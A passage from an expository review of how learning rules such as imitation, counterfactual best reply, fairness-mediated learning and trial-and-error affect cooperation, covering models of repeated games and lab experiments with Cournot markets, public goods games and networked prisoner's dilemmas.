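Cooperation does better if a whole group adopts another group's behaviour. No member then has to start out as a lone cooperator. With the same numbers, a defecting group would copy a cooperative one with probability 0.73, and a cooperative group would copy a defecting one with probability 0.27. Copying between groups favours cooperation whenever r exceeds 1, provided it happens often enough to offset the defectors who arise and spread within groups.

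Nowak (2006), in *Five rules for the evolution of cooperation*, treats such group selection as a separate mechanism from networks. In his model, groups that reach a maximum size n can split in two and displace another group. If selection is weak and splits are rare, cooperation has the advantage when b/c exceeds 1 + n/m, where m is the number of groups. With groups of at most ten, the ratio must exceed 2 if there are ten groups, but only 1.1 if there are a hundred.

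An imitator can copy a successful player's group memberships along with its action, so that it joins the cooperators it copies. In a model of this process, Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, report that cooperation needs the lowest benefit-to-cost ratio when players switch to random groups at an intermediate rate. If random switching is very rare, copying tends to bring everyone into the same groups, where defectors can exploit all the cooperators. If it is too frequent, it separates cooperators from each other.

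### Copying an attitude instead of an action

Copying an action can be a mistake if the copier has different neighbours from its role model, because defecting may earn a lot among cooperators and nothing among defectors. Szolnoki and colleagues therefore let players on a grid copy "emotional profiles" instead. A profile consists of the probability of cooperating with a neighbour who earns the same or less and the probability of cooperating with one who earns more. Players copy each probability separately, using the Fermi rule, and can treat each of their four neighbours differently.

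One profile eventually took over the whole grid in each simulation. In most snowdrift games, players with the winning profile cooperated with less successful neighbours and defected against more successful ones. Half of all actions were then cooperative, in a chequerboard pattern that gave players the highest joint payoff. Ordinary imitators struggle to divide roles this way because copying makes neighbours act alike. Players with the same profile can still act differently because their actions depend on how their payoffs compare with their neighbours'.

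Copying profiles also extended full cooperation to more stag hunts. It raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma too, unless the payoff for cooperating with a defector was too low. Nearly all of this gain came from cooperation with less successful neighbours. Szolnoki and colleagues found very similar results when they replaced the Fermi rule with death–birth updating, so the benefit of copying profiles depends less on the exact copying rule than the benefit of clustering does.

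## Repeated games, where agents learn how to respond to each other

In a single prisoner's dilemma, an agent can learn only which action to take. When the same two agents meet many times, each can also learn a *strategy*, a rule for choosing its next action based on what happened before. The best-known strategy is *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then repeats the partner's previous action. Biologists call cooperation that relies on such responses *direct reciprocity*.

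### One round or many

Suppose two players play five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. As before, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives its partner 3. One player plays tit-for-tat, and the table gives the other's earnings.

| Player's behaviour | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Defects in round 2 only | 2 | 3 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
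| Always defects | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Defects in round 5 only | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 11 |

If a player who has always cooperated had defected in round 2, it would have earned 3 in that round instead of 2. The one-round counterfactual therefore favours defection, as it does in every other round. The long-run counterfactual compares payoffs over the whole game. Defecting in round 2 would gain the player 1 immediately but lose it 3 in the next round, when the partner retaliates, so this counterfactual favours cooperation. Both counterfactuals hold the partner's strategy fixed, but the long-run one lets the partner's actions change in response to the player's.

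The last row is an exception because the partner cannot retaliate after the final round. Many models avoid this by letting the game continue after each round with probability δ, so players never know which round is the last. Defecting once against tit-for-tat then saves the cost c now and loses the benefit b in the next round, if there is one. Cooperation is better if δ exceeds c/b, which is one third in this example.

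Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2024), in *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity*, give a condition that also covers less reliable partners. If the partner cooperates with probability p after cooperation and q after defection, cooperating pays when

p − q > c/(δb).

p − q is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for a partner who always cooperates or always defects. With either of these unconditional partners, defection is the better choice even under the long-run counterfactual. So looking further ahead leads to cooperation only if the partner's strategy already rewards it.

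Imitators face a different difficulty, because a tit-for-tat player who meets only cooperators behaves exactly like an unconditional cooperator, and an observer cannot tell which strategy it is copying. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* that imitators may be unable to infer such conditional strategies correctly. Most models nevertheless let imitators copy a strategy exactly.

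It also matters whom an imitator looks at. Over five rounds against a player who always defects, tit-for-tat earns −1 and the defector earns 3. But two tit-for-tat players earn 10 each, while two defectors earn nothing. Repetition therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem. In a large population with only these two strategies, tit-for-tat earns more on average than defection once more than an eighth of the players use it.

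### Selfish and fair-minded learners

McAvoy and colleagues study pairs who learn such strategies by counterfactual updating. A strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. At each learning step, one player considers a new version of its strategy, with each probability changed by at most 0.1. A *selfish learner* adopts the new version only if it would earn more over the whole game against the partner's current strategy. This is noise-free counterfactual updating, applied to strategies instead of actions.

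The benefit was 2, the cost was 1, and the game continued after each round with probability 0.999. Of 100,000 pairs of selfish learners with random initial strategies, about 6 per cent ended in mutual cooperation. Most of the others ended in mutual defection.

The condition above suggests why. With these payoffs, cooperating is worthwhile only if p − q exceeds about one half. If we draw p and q at random between 0 and 1, the difference is that large 12.5 per cent of the time.

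Once both players always defect, they keep defecting forever. Cooperating occasionally would lower a player's payoff, because its partner would still defect. Preparing to reward the partner's cooperation would leave the player's payoff unchanged, because the partner never cooperates. The rule accepts only changes that raise the payoff, so the player makes neither change.

The alternative rule is *fairness-mediated team learning*, or FMTL. An FMTL learner considers the same kind of alterations but judges them by a different goal. Sometimes it aims for efficiency, and adopts a strategy that raises the two players' total payoff. At other times it aims for fairness, and adopts one that narrows the gap between their payoffs. If the current gap is d, it aims for efficiency with probability

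e^(−d²/(2σ²)),

where σ is its tolerance of inequality, set at 0.1 for this game. It always aims for efficiency when payoffs are equal, but only 61 per cent of the time at a gap of 0.1 and 1 per cent of the time at a gap of 0.3.

When one of the two players used FMTL and the other was selfish, more than 99 per cent of pairs reached mutual cooperation. They did so even if both began by always defecting:

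1. Payoffs are equal at first, so the FMTL learner aims for efficiency and begins to cooperate some of the time.
2. The selfish partner now earns more, so the FMTL learner increasingly aims for fairness and adopts strategies that reduce the partner's advantage.
3. Eventually, one of its strategies rewards cooperation so well that the selfish partner earns more by cooperating too.

The selfish partner follows the same rule as before, but now faces a strategy that makes cooperation profitable. FMTL needs both of its goals, efficiency and fairness. A learner with only the efficiency goal tended to cooperate unconditionally, and its selfish partner exploited it. A learner with only the fairness goal reached equal payoffs, but they were often low.

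The next table gives the share of pairs that reached the highest joint payoff in several repeated games. Each game's payoffs are for mutual cooperation, a lone cooperator, a lone defector and mutual defection, in that order.

| Game | Payoffs | Two selfish learners | One selfish, one FMTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, as above | 1, −1, 2, 0 | 6% | Over 99% |
| Prisoner's dilemma where taking turns is best | 3, −1, 9, 0 | 5% | Over 99% |
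| Prisoner's dilemma where a mismatch is worst | 4, 0, 5, 3 | 3% | 20% |
| Stag hunt | 4, 0, 3, 2 | 38% | 60% |
| Snowdrift | 3, 0, 4, −1 | 25% | 98% |

FMTL helps least in the third and fourth games. A player who starts to cooperate alone lowers the joint payoff in those games, so an FMTL learner has no reason to cooperate first. McAvoy and colleagues tuned σ to each game, but report similar results with a single value.

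An experiment with people also casts doubt on selfish learning. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed data from participants who played 60 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma without knowing that their partner was a computer program. In two versions, participants would have earned most by always cooperating, and the financial incentive to cooperate was equally strong. One program was generous, while the other was designed to gain more from cooperation than the participant did. Cooperation began at 31 per cent with both programs, then rose to 85 per cent with the generous one but only to 33 per cent with the other. Concern for fairness would explain the difference, but so would an attempt to teach the partner a lesson, which makes sense if the partner might be a person who can learn.

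### Competition between learning rules

McAvoy and colleagues then let the learning rules themselves compete. Players from a large population form random pairs and learn for a fixed number of steps, and the rule with the higher average payoff spreads according to the replicator equation. In the prisoner's dilemma with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, the result depended on the number of steps:

| Learning steps before the comparison | Result |
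|---|---|
| Fewer than about 20 | Selfish learning takes over |
| About 20 to 60 | Whichever rule is common enough at the start takes over |
| More than about 60 | FMTL takes over |

FMTL wins in the long run although it never earns more on average than its selfish partner. It succeeds because a player paired with a selfish learner does better by using FMTL than by being selfish too. Under the replicator equation, how fast a strategy spreads depends on payoffs across all pairs, so a strategy does not spread merely because it beats its partner. But in the Cournot markets discussed earlier, imitators gained from doing better than best repliers in the same market.

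A supplementary test replaced counterfactual updating with imitation in a population of 100. A selfish imitator compared its payoff against a third player with a role model's payoff against the same player, then used the Fermi rule with β = 1 to decide whether to copy the role model's strategy. Each probability in the copied strategy could differ from the original by up to 0.01. FMTL imitators compared total payoffs or payoff gaps instead.

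Populations of selfish imitators again earned relatively little. As the share of FMTL imitators grew, both types earned more, and a selfish imitator would always have gained by switching to FMTL. McAvoy and colleagues conclude that the benefits come from the learners' goals and not from counterfactual updating.

The one difference was that caring only about efficiency also raised everyone's payoffs under imitation, but left learners open to exploitation under counterfactual updating. An imitator can adopt a strategy that a learner with different goals developed, so learners with different goals stay less distinct than they would if each revised its own strategy.

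### Learning in pairs and copying across a population

In the *hypergame* of Zhang and colleagues, players differ in the actions they can take. This game also has two levels. Players update counterfactually within pairs, and successful sets of actions spread across the population. A cooperator again loses 1 and gives the partner 3, but if either player opts out, both get 0.25.

The table shows what happens when both members of a pair have the same two actions. The rates and payoffs follow from the formulas for the two kinds of pairs.

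| β | Cooperate or defect: cooperation rate | Average payoff | Cooperate or opt out: cooperation rate | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | 0.95 | 52% | 0.75 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.54 | 77% | 1.40 |
| 10 | Almost 0% | 0.00 | Almost 100% | 2.00 |

More accurate learning thus ends cooperation in one kind of pair and makes it nearly complete in the other. These players have no conditional strategies and consider only one round at a time, but they can still respond to a defector by opting out.

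Zhang and colleagues let three sets of actions compete: the two in the table and one that allows players to defect or opt out. At β = 0.1, players who could defect or opt out usually took over. At β = 1, the outcome depended on the initial mix. At β = 10, players who could cooperate or opt out took over from almost every starting point.

The winners at β = 10 earned 0.125 against players who could defect or opt out, while those players earned 0.525. But the winners earned 2 when they played each other. As with FMTL, they succeeded in the population because they did well together.

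### Three kinds of reciprocity

Pal and colleagues ask what happens when players can choose whose behaviour to respond to. Under *direct reciprocity*, players respond to how their current partner has treated them. Under *indirect reciprocity*, they also consider how the partner has treated others. Under *generalised reciprocity*, they respond to how the last person they met treated them, whoever that was.

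All three kinds of reciprocity can sustain cooperation as an equilibrium, but players can forgive far fewer defections under generalised reciprocity than under direct reciprocity. The model has 50 players, a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1. If each pair expects to meet very many times, the formulas allow players to forgive up to 80 per cent of defections under direct reciprocity, but only about 8 per cent under generalised reciprocity. Under generalised reciprocity, a player who suffers a defection defects against the next player it meets, who is rarely the one responsible, so defectors suffer little of the harm they start.

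In the simulations, players copied each other by the Fermi rule with β = 10 and occasionally tried a random strategy. When this exploration was very rare and generalised reciprocity was the only kind available, the population mostly defected, even in long games. Adding it to the other two kinds of reciprocity also lowered cooperation in most settings.

Under imitation, strategies that earn the same can replace each other by chance. When everyone cooperates, direct and generalised reciprocity earn the same, so generalised reciprocity can take over. Defectors then exploit the players who use it, and the population rarely returns to cooperation.

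When players tried a random strategy in about a tenth of their revisions, cooperation through direct reciprocity dominated. At much lower or higher rates of exploration, cooperation fell to about 50 per cent, and all three kinds of reciprocity were roughly equally common. Although Pal and colleagues describe this as a contrast between players who mainly imitate and players who explore, the update rule was the same throughout, and players still imitated in about nine revisions in ten at the best rate of exploration.

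### The update rule and the range of strategies

A simpler model shows why exploration helps imitators. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) studies 100 players with three strategies: always defect, always cooperate, and a forgiving tit-for-tat that cooperates after 10 per cent of defections. The benefit of cooperation is 1 and its cost is 0.7, and players use the Fermi rule with β = 10.

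| Share of revisions that are random | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.4% | Close to 0% |
| About 2.5% to 6% | About 90% |
| 100% | 57% |

Without defectors, forgiving tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation both earn 0.3 per round, so imitators drift between them. Once more than 22 per cent of players cooperate unconditionally, a single defector earns more than anyone else, and defection spreads.

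Frequent mutation prevents this by always keeping a few defectors in the population. In each round with a defector, a forgiving tit-for-tat player loses 0.07 on average and an unconditional cooperator loses 0.7, so imitators come to prefer tit-for-tat. Mutation also keeps introducing tit-for-tat players into a population of defectors, which makes it easier for them to pass the tipping point.

Cooperation also depends on which strategies mutation produces. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) uses a form of mutation that often sets the probabilities of cooperating close to 0 or 1. In populations of at least 1,000, imitators then reached high levels of cooperation even when the cost was 99.7 per cent of the benefit. With only 100 players and a mutation rate of 1 in 10,000, payoffs stayed low in many prisoner's dilemmas.

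Completely uniform mutation made the process much less effective. The strategies with only p and q show why. If the cost is 95 per cent of the benefit, cooperating raises a player's payoff in a long game only if the partner's p − q exceeds 0.95. Uniform random draws produce such a partner about 0.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 12 per cent for Nowak's method.

In these studies, the imitation rule stayed the same while cooperation went from rare to nearly universal, so the failures under rare mutation don't show that imitation itself prevents cooperation in repeated games. Counterfactual learners depend on the available alternatives too. In the hypergame, replacing defection with opting out moved highly accurate learners from almost no cooperation to almost full cooperation. McAvoy and colleagues also cite simulations by Stewart and Plotkin in which selfish learners were more likely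 to end in mutual defection if they considered only small changes to their strategies.

Some differences come from how agents revise their strategies. The selfish learners of McAvoy and colleagues never adopt a strategy that earns exactly the same as their own, so they remain stuck in mutual defection. Under the Fermi rule, imitators copy an equally successful strategy half the time, so they can drift out of both defection and cooperation. But counterfactual learners who used the Fermi function would drift too, so this difference comes from noise rather than from whether agents imitate or reason counterfactually.

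McAvoy and colleagues come closest to comparing the two rules directly, since they tested both with the same kind of strategies. But their counterfactual learners formed isolated pairs, made no mistakes and tried changes of up to 0.1 to their strategies. Their imitators belonged to a population of 100, often made mistakes and changed the strategies they copied by no more than 0.01. Any of these settings could explain a difference in cooperation between the two tests.

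## Experiments with people: which rule they use and what follows

In the models so far, the modeller chooses each agent's update rule, but experimenters have to infer the rule from what people do. They often do this by varying what participants can see. Participants who do not know what others earned cannot copy the highest earner, and those who know nothing about the payoffs of untried actions cannot compare them with the payoff they received. If participants behave differently when given one of these kinds of information, they have presumably used it.

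### Markets where firms see each other's profits

In 1999, Huck, Normann and Oechssler tested how seeing each rival's output and profit affects competition in Cournot markets, with participants acting as firms. According to Apesteguia and colleagues, participants who knew just enough to work out a best reply moved to the Nash equilibrium, while those who also saw this information about their rivals competed more fiercely. Offerman, Potters and Sonnemans reported the same pattern in 2002. Classical game theory predicts no effect from seeing rivals' profits, because they don't change a firm's best reply. Imitators do need this information, and output rose as Vega-Redondo's theorem would suggest.

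The theorem fails if one firm has even a small cost advantage, so Apesteguia and colleagues tested whether such an advantage would also soften competition between people. In their experiment, 45 students played 60 rounds in fixed groups of three. The price was 120 minus total output, production cost nothing, and each firm could produce between 20 and 40. Joint profit was highest at 20 each, the Nash output was 30 and the Walrasian output was 40. Participants knew none of this; they chose among 40 numbered actions and then saw everyone's action and payoff. In eight of the fifteen groups, one firm also received a bonus of 50 points per round, which the experimenters did not mention.

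| Groups | Average output | Profit compared with the Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with equal costs | 34.1 | −39.8% |
| Eight with a bonus for one firm | 34.7 | −42.2% |

Profits do not include the bonus. Simulated imitators earned over a third more when one firm had the bonus, but people earned slightly less, a difference that was not statistically significant. In both treatments, the most common output was 40. If all three firms choose 40, none of them earns anything from sales.

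Participants may have discounted the bonus when judging which actions worked. Whenever two firms chose the same action and one earned 50 more, an attentive participant could tell that the action was not the reason. A simulated imitator cannot do this. The average output of 34 was also well below 40, so participants did not always copy the most successful firm.

### How people learn to stop imitating

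Most of these experiments lasted 40 to 60 rounds. Friedman, Huck and colleagues ran 1,200 rounds of four seconds each in *From Imitation to Collusion* (2013 working paper, published in a journal in 2015). Half of their 72 participants played in markets of two firms and half in markets of three, with new rivals every 400 rounds. After each round, participants saw every firm's output and profit, but they did not know how output determined profit.

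The price was 120 divided by total output. Each unit cost 10 to produce, and each firm received 10 points per round regardless of output. The table compares the theoretical outcomes for two firms with what the participants did.

| Two-firm markets | Output per firm | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Highest joint profit | 0.10 | 69.0 |
| Nash equilibrium | 3.00 | 40.0 |
| Walrasian outcome | 6.00 | 10.0 |
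| Median in rounds 1–50 | 4.54 | 23.7 |
| Median in rounds 1–400 | 3.17 | 35.5 |
| Median in rounds 401–800 | 0.57 | 63.1 |
| Median in rounds 801–1,200 | 0.28 | 68.5 |

Competition was fierce in the first 50 rounds, as in the earlier experiments. Output then fell below the Nash level until the typical pair was colluding almost perfectly. Not every pair did so, since the mean output in the last 400 rounds was still 1.34. In three-firm markets, median output fell from 3.46 in the first 50 rounds to 2.08 in the last 400, which is below the Nash output of 2.67 but far from full collusion.

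Friedman and colleagues estimated how participants in the two-firm markets adjusted their output. In the first 50 rounds, participants closed about 60 per cent of the gap when their rival had produced more, but hardly moved when it had produced less. This fits imitation of the higher earner, because the larger producer earns more. In the last 50 rounds, they closed about 42 per cent of the gap when the rival had produced more and 32 per cent when it had produced less. They had largely switched to *matching*, which means following the rival in either direction, whatever it earned.

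They also used a rule called *win-continue, lose-reverse*, under which a firm repeats its last change in output if its own profit rose and reverses it if its profit fell. Matching makes this rule lead towards collusion. Suppose both firms produce 3. If only one firm cuts its output to 2, its profit falls from 40 to 38, and it goes back to 3. If both cut to 2, each earns 50, and both continue.

Matching also deters cheating, as tit-for-tat does, because when one firm raises its output, its rival soon does the same. In two-firm markets, the average spell of collusion grew from 24 rounds in the first 400 rounds to 174 in the last 400.

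Participants learned to collude without learning to work out a best reply. After some sessions, Friedman and colleagues paid participants for correct answers to questions about the game. All twelve who had played in two-firm markets knew that a firm gains by producing more when both are restricting output. But none knew that producing 3 earned more than producing 6 when the rival produced 3.

### When seeing the alternatives reduces cooperation

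Huck, Leutgeb and Oprea (2017), in *Payoff information hampers the evolution of cooperation*, tested whether pairs like these do better when they know what their other options are worth. In their experiment, 36 pairs played a similar game for 600 rounds of eight seconds each. Actions ranged from 0.1 (fully cooperative) to 6 (fully competitive). Each player earned 3.45 euro cents per round if both fully cooperated, 2 cents if both played the Nash equilibrium action of 3, and 0.5 cents if both fully competed.

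Every participant saw both players' actions and payoffs. In half the pairs, participants also saw a curve showing what every other action would have earned them in the last round, given their partner's action. Counterfactual updating requires this information. The table gives average actions, and lower numbers mean more cooperation.

| Rounds | Without the curve | With the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 3.65 | 3.37 |
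| 26–300 | 2.22 | 2.93 |
| 301–600 | 1.23 | 2.62 |

At first, the curve made people less competitive. Participants without it tended to copy a partner who earned more, while those with it moved towards their best reply. Later, the participants without the curve were the less competitive group. In the last 300 rounds, median earnings were €9.56 without the curve and €6.01 with it. Full cooperation would have paid €10.35 over those rounds and the Nash equilibrium €6.00, so participants with the curve typically earned what best reply would predict.

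Huck and colleagues argue that people give up a rule more readily when it fails badly. Imitation led to very low earnings, so participants dropped it and turned to matching and to "win-continue, lose-reverse". Best reply earned a tolerable amount, and participants with the curve mostly kept to it.

The curve also showed players what they could gain by cheating. Once converted to cents, the payoff formula of Friedman and colleagues gives the same earnings at all three reference points. By that formula, two players who fully cooperate would each see that an action of about 1 would have earned them 5.5 cents instead of 3.45. But the curve shows the one-round counterfactual, in which the partner does not respond. If the partner makes the same change, each earns only 3 cents.

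The experiment is therefore evidence against counterfactual updating as a way to sustain cooperation between two players who meet hundreds of times. It isn't evidence for imitation, because the pairs without the curve cooperated only after they had stopped imitating. Agents with a fixed rule could not have made that change. Imitators would have ended up near 6 and earned 0.5 cents per round, while counterfactual learners would have ended up near 3 and earned 2 cents.

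The results from the first 25 rounds match those of the experiments of 1999 and 2002, in which participants who could work out a best reply competed less than those who could see their rivals' profits. Only the later rounds seem to contradict those experiments. Huck and colleagues found a similar reversal in games of 1,200 and 2,400 shorter rounds, though participants with the curve colluded slightly more in those games.

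### Showing people what others earn

Showing people what others earned reduces cooperation in public goods games and collusion in markets. *Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games* (Fiala and Suetens, 2017) combined 71 public goods studies, with 5,565 participants, and 18 market studies, with 1,339. All used fixed groups of more than two people who could not communicate. Contributions were about 12 percentage points lower when participants saw what each group member had earned, after allowing for group size, the return on contributions and other feedback. Collusion in markets was also substantially lower.

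Seeing what each member had *chosen* had the opposite effect. It was associated with contributions about 6 percentage points higher, and with more collusion in markets once the analysis controlled for information about earnings. This agrees with the market experiments, where players need to know only a rival's action to match it, but also need to know its profit to imitate whoever is more successful.

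These are mostly comparisons between experiments that also differ in other ways, and only about a ninth of the public goods treatments showed individual earnings. Fiala and Suetens also mention explanations other than imitation, such as that information about earnings may make people think more about money or make them more aware of inequality. In public goods games, however, the information made practically no difference in the first round, before anyone had seen a result to copy. For markets, the first-round estimate is too imprecise to tell whether the information made a difference. Fiala and Suetens also cite a Cournot experiment in which information about profits increased collusion when firms could communicate.

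van den Berg, Molleman and Weissing (2015), in *Focus on the success of others leads to selfish behavior*, compared people who prefer different kinds of information. In the first part, 200 participants played several games in groups of five. Before each decision, they could pay a small fee to look at up to four pieces of information about the other members' previous choices and payoffs. Most requests were either for the choices of all four others or for the choices and payoffs of two. Of the 145 people who requested information in all three social games, 69 consistently looked mainly at choices and 23 consistently looked mainly at success.

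A month later, 160 of the participants returned. The experimenters formed 16 groups of people who looked at choices, 8 groups of people who looked at success and 8 mixed groups. Each group played 20 rounds of a social dilemma. Groups that looked at choices cooperated significantly more than groups that looked at success, and earned more as a result. The mixed groups were in between.

Because participants chose what to look at, the two types may also have differed in how much they wanted to cooperate. But in the first round, before they had seen anything, 36 per cent of one type and 35 per cent of the other cooperated. When van den Berg and colleagues simulated groups that responded to information as the participants had, they found a similar gap in cooperation.

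Participants who looked at success behaved much like imitators in the models. They were most likely to switch when others had earned a lot more with the opposite choice. But when the difference was small, they usually kept their own choice, whereas imitators following the Fermi rule copy half the time when payoffs are equal. Among participants who looked at choices, those who had cooperated were more likely to continue the more cooperators they saw, while those who had defected switched to cooperation 35 per cent of the time, however many others had cooperated.

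*Social learning and the demise of costly cooperation in humans* (Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, 2017) varied the information given to players in a public goods game where each could contribute up to 20 units. Information about others never raised cooperation and usually lowered it. In every treatment with information, the median contribution had fallen below 3 units by the final round, and in five of the eight social learning treatments it was zero. Cooperation was lowest when participants could see how successful players behaved, and they preferred to copy those players rather than common behaviour.

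In both experiments, attention to success reduced cooperation, but the experiments differed in how many people attended to it. Among van den Berg and colleagues' consistent participants, three times as many looked at choices as at success. The difference may arise because these participants decided what to look at and paid for it, whereas Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West decided what each participant would see. People may copy success when they are shown it but not seek it out. In an online experiment, *Social learning strategies and cooperative behaviour*, contributions also fitted copying high earners better than copying the majority or prestigious people.

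Other behaviour can look like copying. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West also analysed 288 players who received no information between rounds. Those who had contributed less than their groupmates tended to contribute more in the next round, even though they could not see what the others had contributed. The cause is *regression to the mean*. If contributions vary by chance, an unusually low one will probably be followed by a higher one. Without a control group that receives no information, researchers can therefore overestimate how strongly people copy each other. To deal with a related problem, Friedman and colleagues simulated players with known rules and checked that their method could distinguish imitation from matching.

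### Learning from one's own earnings

In a typical public goods experiment, people contribute about half their money at first and less as the game goes on. One explanation is that many participants are willing to cooperate but stop when others contribute less than they do. Another is that they do not understand the game at first and gradually discover that contributing costs them money.

Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* (2021), tested the second explanation by asking how easily a player could make this discovery. A player who contributes one unit gets back m = r/N and loses 1 − m. But the player's earnings also depend on the other N − 1 members, whose contributions can hide the loss. Burton-Chellew and West measure a player's influence on their own earnings, when m is below 1, as

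(1 − m) / [(1 − m) + m(N − 1)].

With four players and a return factor of 2, m is 0.5 and the influence is 25 per cent. The influence is lower in larger groups and when contributions have a higher return, so people in those conditions should take longer to learn that contributing does not pay.

In one experiment, 216 people each put up to 20 coins per round into a "black box" that returned some number of coins. They were playing a public goods game but did not know that other people were involved. They could not imitate anyone, respond to unfairness or calculate what another choice would have earned, so they could improve only by trial and error.

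| Group size | Return per coin (m) | Influence | Share of coins put in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 43% | Fell from 46% to 15% in 16 rounds |
| 12 | 0.4 | 12% | Just over 50% at the end |
| 3 | 0.8 | 11% | Just over 50% at the end |

Burton-Chellew and West then analysed 237 ordinary public goods games with 17,940 participants. Contributions started at 49 per cent on average and fell by 2.4 percentage points per round. As in the black box, they fell faster when players had more influence on their own earnings. Influence mattered less when players could see their groupmates' earnings, presumably because they could see directly that low contributors earned more. People therefore seem to learn from their own earnings, and from other people's when they can see them.

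Ten further games had a return factor above the group size, where imitation and counterfactual updating differ most if everyone shares one pot. The 255 participants began by contributing 66 per cent on average, and contributions trended upward more strongly when players had more influence. Imitators who looked only at their groupmates would have moved in the other direction. The changes were small because influence never exceeded about 11 per cent in these games.

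A player who learns by trial and error compares their own earnings from different rounds, without looking at anyone else or calculating what another choice would have earned. This can undermine cooperation or support it, depending on whether players' choices move together. In the black box, it pushed people away from cooperation, as counterfactual updating would, because the others' contributions did not move in step with their own. In the two-firm markets, the trial-and-error rule "win-continue, lose-reverse" led to cooperation because matching made the firms change their output together.

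Several related experiments support the idea that people learn from their own payoffs. *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* reports that participants learned to contribute less even when they played with computers that chose at random. *Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games* (Burton-Chellew, Nax and West, 2015) found that a rule aimed at raising one's own income explained individual behaviour best. Once the consequences of cooperating became clearer, participants no longer tended to cooperate when others did. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) bases its title's claim on an experiment with 616 people that separated information about a player's own payoff from information about others' decisions.

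Researchers still disagree about how many people misunderstand the game. According to Burton-Chellew and West, early studies put the share at about half, while some more recent ones put it at 4 to 10 per cent. Their analysis of the 237 games uses group averages, so it can't identify the rule any one person followed. But none of the fairness or altruism explanations they tested fitted the rate of decline as well.

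### Do people copy their neighbours?

On networks, clusters of cooperators can spread if players copy successful neighbours, so it matters whether people do this. Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, set out to measure people's update rules directly. Their participants played a prisoner's dilemma with their immediate neighbours on a grid, which created many different situations where someone might copy a neighbour. People changed their action spontaneously more often than many models assume. These changes play the role of mutation and can break up the clusters on which cooperation depends.

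Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, compared the decisions of 400 players in 15 groups with fixed neighbours on a grid and 10 groups whose members changed places after every round. They concluded that the way people update their strategies does not promote cooperation in social networks.

Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, varied whether players could see their neighbours' earnings. They placed 144 participants on grids of 16, where each person played a prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours for 50 rounds. Everyone saw what their neighbours had chosen, but only 80 participants also saw what those neighbours had earned. The more a neighbour out-earned them, the more likely these 80 were to switch to that neighbour's action.

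Yet this imitation had little effect on cooperation, which fell from about 50 per cent to about 30 per cent within ten rounds in both treatments. Grujić and Lenaerts found no significant difference between the treatments in how often each participant cooperated. In a second analysis, which used every decision, seeing earnings did lower cooperation. The estimated rate halfway through was about 33 per cent with the information and 40 per cent without it. But that analysis treated 7,200 decisions by 144 people as independent, so it probably overstates the certainty of the result.

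Cooperating in this game cost 1 and gave a neighbour 5, so the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeded the number of neighbours, as Ohtsuki and colleagues' condition requires. Defectors nevertheless earned more than cooperators. The condition assumes a large population and a particular form of copying, whereas these grids were small and people often changed their action for other reasons. If people compare themselves with one neighbour at a time, as under the Fermi rule, even a higher ratio might not help cooperators.

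Cimini and Sánchez worked backwards from behaviour observed in at least five experiments. People who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if many of their neighbours had cooperated. People who had just defected cooperated with a fixed, low probability, whatever their neighbours had done. Researchers call this pattern *moody conditional cooperation*, and van den Berg and colleagues found much the same pattern among participants who looked at others' choices.

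Cimini and Sánchez simulated players who behaved in this way and revised the probabilities under various update rules. They then checked which rules kept the probabilities close to those observed, with a realistic rate of cooperation that did not depend on the network:

| Update rule | Result in the simulations |
|---|---|
| Four kinds of payoff-based imitation | Cooperation depended on the network and often disappeared |
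| Copying a random neighbour | Cooperation stayed near its starting level |
| Best reply | Everyone defected on every network |
| Reinforcement learning | About 30 per cent cooperated on every network |

In the *reinforcement learning* version, which resembles the aspiration rule described earlier, players became more likely to repeat an action that met their aspiration and less likely to repeat one that did not. This version produced the 30 per cent figure only when the aspiration was between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. When it was above the payoff for mutual cooperation, about half the players cooperated. Only reinforcement learning reproduced all the features of the experiments.

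Cimini and Sánchez included only the noise-free limit of counterfactual updating, so their test is less decisive about that rule than it appears. In additive games, noisy counterfactual learners also cooperate at a rate that does not depend on how the network connects them. It is not known whether they would also reproduce the moody pattern.

Cimini and Sánchez conclude from most of the earlier experiments that people do not take payoffs into account, while Grujić and Lenaerts found that they do. Both could be right if people respond mainly to what their neighbours do and only slightly to what they earn. An experiment would then need a control group without payoff information to detect the response to earnings. An earlier experiment by Kirchkamp and Nagel found no effect of payoff information, but it had no such control group, since participants saw either each neighbour's payoff or the average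 payoffs for cooperators and defectors.

### What people imagine after playing

Counterfactual updating assumes that players imagine a change in their own action. Stefania Pighin, Ruth Byrne and Katya Tentori examined what people actually imagine. *New paper on counterfactual thoughts about cooperation in social dilemmas* summarises their three experiments, which used the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the game of chicken (also called the snowdrift game). After playing, participants thought about how things could have turned out differently. They imagined that the *other* player had made a different decision, whether the outcome was good or bad and whatever either player had chosen.

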